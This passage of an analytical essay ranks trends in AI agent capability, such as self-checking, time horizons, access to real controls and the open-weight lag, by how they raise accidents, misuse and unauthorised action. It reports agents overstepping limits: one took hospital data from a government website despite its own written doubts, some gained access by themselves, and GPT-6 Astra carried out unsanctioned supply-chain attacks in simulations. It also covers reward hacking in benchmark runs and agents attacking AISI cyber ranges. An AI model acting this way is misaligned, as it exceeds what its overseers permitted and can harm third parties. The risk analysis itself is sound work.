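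Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written the work. They also might have preferred their own approach. But a second run on one of the papers, with GPT-5.6 Sol and a different harness, had nearly all the same failures. A planning agent that behaved like this might note that its flood model ignores blocked drains but recommend the plan anyway. Disclosing the gap is better than hiding it, but it can make the plan safer only if somebody reads the note.

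Nobody regularly measures how well agents detect and repair their own silent failures, so we don't know how fast this ability is improving. Progress may be faster for standard solvers than for new problems. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) points out that reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer. Developers could train an agent on thousands of pump simulations with trusted reference results, but they don't have thousands of emergencies with known right answers.

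### How long agents can work alone

METR's time horizon is the length of task an agent can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR has people do the tasks, runs the agent on the same tasks, and fits a curve of the agent's success rate against human time. The horizon measures task difficulty, so an agent with a 12-hour horizon may finish a task that takes a person 12 hours in far less time.

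An agent's time horizon depends heavily on the success rate required. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR's data in October 2026 gave Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours at 50% success and 70 minutes at 80%. If the agent failed at a constant rate per hour of work, its 80% horizon would be nearly four hours, which is ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or 32%, of its 50% horizon. The much lower figure of 70 minutes is consistent with failures clustering in particular tasks, since some fairly short tasks contain something the agent can't do.

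Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that a 50% success threshold doesn't measure reliable performance. This is a good objection for a hospital, which needs the plan to work the first time, but a weaker one for an attacker who can fail several times unnoticed. METR doesn't publish a 99% time horizon because measuring one would require many more tasks, all very short. It expects the trend at 99% to be similar, since the trends at 50% and 80% are similar to each other.

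METR's tests also reached a ceiling. In May 2026 it warned that its tasks could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. The uncertainty was large even below that, with a 95% interval of about 5 to 61 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. METR's update of 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), used a new set of tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra complete tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months. At that rate, it would grow tenfold in a year. But most of the human completion times for the new tasks are estimates.

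Cheating makes the horizon harder to interpret. METR searches the runs for reward hacking, and human reviewers decide how to score suspicious ones. A run that exploited a loophole should count as a failure when measuring how much honest work the agent can do. But finding loopholes is part of the ability that matters when assessing what an agent might do without authorisation, so counting such runs as failures understates that hazard.

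Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, lists differences between METR's tasks and real work, most of which METR has acknowledged. The tasks are scored automatically, involve no other agents, seldom involve scarce resources, and rarely penalize mistakes. An evacuation differs from them in all four ways.

Data from inside the companies is less impressive. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* update of November 2026 estimates how often agents complete real research tasks on their own. From March to October, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. These figures contradict one interpretation of OpenAI's earlier figures, which ran only to July, that success on real tasks had stopped growing.

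Growth may still be much slower than the benchmarks suggest. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam estimates the 80% horizon on real tasks, meaning the length of task that agents complete 80% of the time. His estimate is about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for ambiguous requests and faulty tools, and 9 minutes at Google. Horizons extrapolated from METR's chart are 33 and 41 times as long. Part of the gap arises because METR measures task length by timing people who are new to the task, and an expert who knows the project might be up to ten times faster. That could explain most of the difference at 50% success, where OpenAI's figures imply a horizon of around three hours and METR's imply a work week. At 80% success, it still leaves at least a threefold gap, so moving from benchmarks to real work seems to shorten the 80% horizon more than the 50% horizon.

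Success also depends on the type of task. OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run and 35% of those that involved launching one. If simulation is similar, agents will become useful for monitoring a solver sooner than for setting one up.

All these speeds could change if AI speeds up AI research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR investigated Anthropic for 11 weeks and estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Naam objects that Anthropic had METR redact the most compelling evidence, and cites two economists who found that higher spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the acceleration. Outsiders can't settle this without the redacted material.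 In *AI #197*, a newsletter from December 2026, thezvi names GPT-6.2 Astra as the latest frontier model and finds it more intelligent than its predecessors but less useful in many ways. A planning office therefore shouldn't assume that each new model will plan better than the last.

### Live data and real controls

A simulated attack or plan needs a way into the real world to do harm. The closest tests of this are the cyber ranges of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which are simulated computer networks that an agent has to attack in a set sequence. AISI tested a newer version of Claude Mythos Preview than it had before. This version completed one range, The Last Ones, in 6 of 10 attempts and another, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes the first as a 32-step attack on a company network and the second as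 a 7-step attack on an industrial control system.

If every step were equally hard, these results would imply a per-step success rate of 98.4% on The Last Ones and 84% on Cooling Tower. Cooling Tower, the industrial attack, evidently contains harder steps, although its lower step count alone would have suggested that it was easier.

The ranges are also easier than many real targets because they are small and the agent starts with access to the network. AISI notes that they also have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off an alert. If each attempt has a 30% chance of success, ten independent attempts give a 97% chance of at least one success. If each failed attempt had a 50% chance of alerting a defender who then shut the attacker out, the overall chance would drop to 46%. Rehearsing on an accurate simulator would restore much of the benefit of repeated attempts.

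Neither range tests an agent that has permission to operate real equipment, and no public series seems to track how many agents do. The number depends mainly on decisions by people such as a water company's managers, but an agent can also get access by itself, as OpenAI's agents did in July. AISI reported in September that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that others then install, more often than earlier OpenAI models had.

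Access to live data has a more mixed effect on the hazards than control does. A health office whose agent receives bed counts every morning can see a forecast go wrong within days. But live data could also let an attacker validate a plan that would otherwise go untested because it is secret. Someone with live pressure readings from a factory could check a model of the factory without asking anyone who works there.

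### Models for situations that nobody has modelled

Agents can write working simulators from a description, although the best agent reached the pass mark on only 41% of WorldSolver's tasks. In a real emergency, deciding what to model is harder than writing the simulator. The two rejected research papers and METR's new tests of judgement are evidence that agents still do this badly.

In one of these tasks, models designed new AI evaluations for METR's researchers, and METR's staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Faisal reports that Claude Opus 5.5 was "borderline above the bar" on the design task, where every model had been clearly below it a year before. METR has too few such tasks to estimate a rate.

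None of this tests physical modelling, and an agent might be better at seeing what matters in a flood than in a research question. But in both cases, the agent isn't given a score to improve. Progress on such tasks would help officials most in emergencies that have no prepared model, and it would also help an attacker whose target no existing simulator covers.

### Cheaper runs and freely available models

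EasyFoam's runs cost $0.34 each, but cheap runs are mainly useful if something can pick out the good ones. If each run had an independent 6% chance of being acceptable, fifty runs would cost $17 and have a 95% chance of including at least one good result. A reliable check would let the user find it, but without one the user would have about three good results mixed in with the bad ones. The real gain is smaller because failures cluster, so an agent may fail the same task all fifty times.

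Agents cost much more to use on difficult work. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a test in which agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model, with up to $10,000 to spend per run. People had spent about $2,500 on each 1% improvement, though this estimate is very uncertain. For six models, METR calculated that a person becomes better value than the agent at a budget between $0 and $3,300. GPT-5.5 improved the speed by about 1%, and Claude Opus 4.8 by about 1.5%.

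Spending on agents is rising fast. The median OpenAI researcher's daily agent use was worth $2,400 at list prices in October 2026, 62% more than in September. These figures measure how much work people give to agents. The price of the same job could meanwhile be falling, but the figures don't show whether it is.

Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, and its developer can't withdraw it, monitor its use or stop people from removing its safeguards. In AISI's 2025 tests of cyber ability, open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by six to ten months. The gaps were narrower in its 2026 comparison, but AISI warns that this doesn't predict whether open models will match the later jump by Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

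If horizons double every 4.2 months, as METR's results since late 2024 imply, a model that trails by six to ten months has between a fifth and two-fifths of the leader's horizon. A shorter lag gives defenders less time between learning what a closed model can do and facing attackers who have a similar model without safeguards, though it doesn't make the best agents more capable.

### A ranking

Reliable self-checking would raise the hazards most because it makes most of the other improvements more dangerous. It lets an agent get dependable results from inexpensive runs and correct its mistakes during long plans. It would also remove the protection described in the previous section, that a novice can't tell a working simulation from one that has failed silently. The time horizon partly measures the same ability, because an agent that repairs its errors can complete longer tasks.

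| Trend, most important first | Accidents from misplaced trust | Misuse | Unauthorised action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable self-checking | Fewer, if people keep reviewing | More effective | More effective, harder to notice |
| Access to real controls | More, and more serious | More serious | More serious |
| Longer autonomous work | More, because there is more to review | More effective | More effective |
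| Models for new situations | More at first, as people use them where nobody can check | More targets | More options |
| Shorter open-weight lag | Little change | More people able to try | Harder to stop |
| Cheaper runs | Slightly more | More attempts | More attempts |

The case for putting self-checking first rests on the idea that it reduces accidents while helping attackers and disobedient agents. Whether it reduces accidents depends on how people use the better agent. Suppose an office asks for 100 plans, 20 of them are wrong and a reviewer catches 16, so 4 wrong plans take effect. If a better agent gets only 2 of the 100 wrong and the office stops reviewing, accidents fall by half. But if the office also asks for five times as many plans because the agent is so convenient, 10 wrong plans take effect, and accidents more than double.

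For an office that acts in good faith, an agent's access to real systems therefore matters more than its ability to check its own work. A wrong recommendation to open a floodgate causes no harm until somebody acts on it, but an agent that controls the gate can flood a street before anyone reads the plan.

The effect of better self-checking on misuse is clearer. But self-checks can't show whether the numbers match the real target, so an attacker would also need measurements. A skilled team is more likely to have them than a lone novice, so better self-checking would probably help the team more.

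An agent might notice that it is exceeding its instructions and still continue. The model that took hospital data from a government website wrote down its doubts and carried on, much as the research agents noted their reviewers' objections and kept their approach. If training makes agents better at checking whether a plan will work but not whether anyone has permitted it, their unauthorised plans become more likely to succeed.

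Access decides how much harm follows from accidents and from agents that stay within their harness, but not from every attack. In a biological attack, a person carries out the plan, so materials and laboratory skill matter more than any connection to equipment. In a cyberattack, the agent can gain access that it wasn't given.

Longer autonomous work ranks third, although it is the fastest-moving of the measured trends. Its headline numbers come from automatically scored software tasks, and agents perform far worse on real tasks. Agents' ability to build new models for new situations could matter more, but current agents do poorly on the tests closest to this ability. Lower cost ranks last because producing a plan more cheaply does not make it more accurate.

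### What would change the order

A blind test of silent failures would be the best way to check which trend should rank first. Researchers could give agents several hundred finished simulations, some with planted errors like the missing seal in the carbon dioxide reservoir, and count the errors found and the correct files approved. If agents caught 99% of the errors and approved nearly all the correct files, the hazard from self-checking would already exist. Access would then rank first, since it would be the main thing left to limit.

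Experiments with real planners matter too, because they could show whether people keep reviewing an agent's work as carefully after a year of good results as on the first day. If they did, better self-checking would cut accidents and might do more good than harm.

Length of work would rank higher if agents completed AISI's cyber ranges about as often with defenders present as without them, because agents could then gain access to real controls without anyone granting it. It would also rank higher if an investigation found that an agent had built a copy of a real network and practised on it before acting.

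The lag between closed and open-weight models would rise to second for misuse if a freely available model completed Cooling Tower within a month or two of the best closed model. The companies' safeguards and monitoring would then provide very little protection. If researchers began accepting agents' answers to their unpublished research questions, agents' ability to model unfamiliar situations should rank higher, and officials would have less reason to assume that agents can't model a new kind of emergency.
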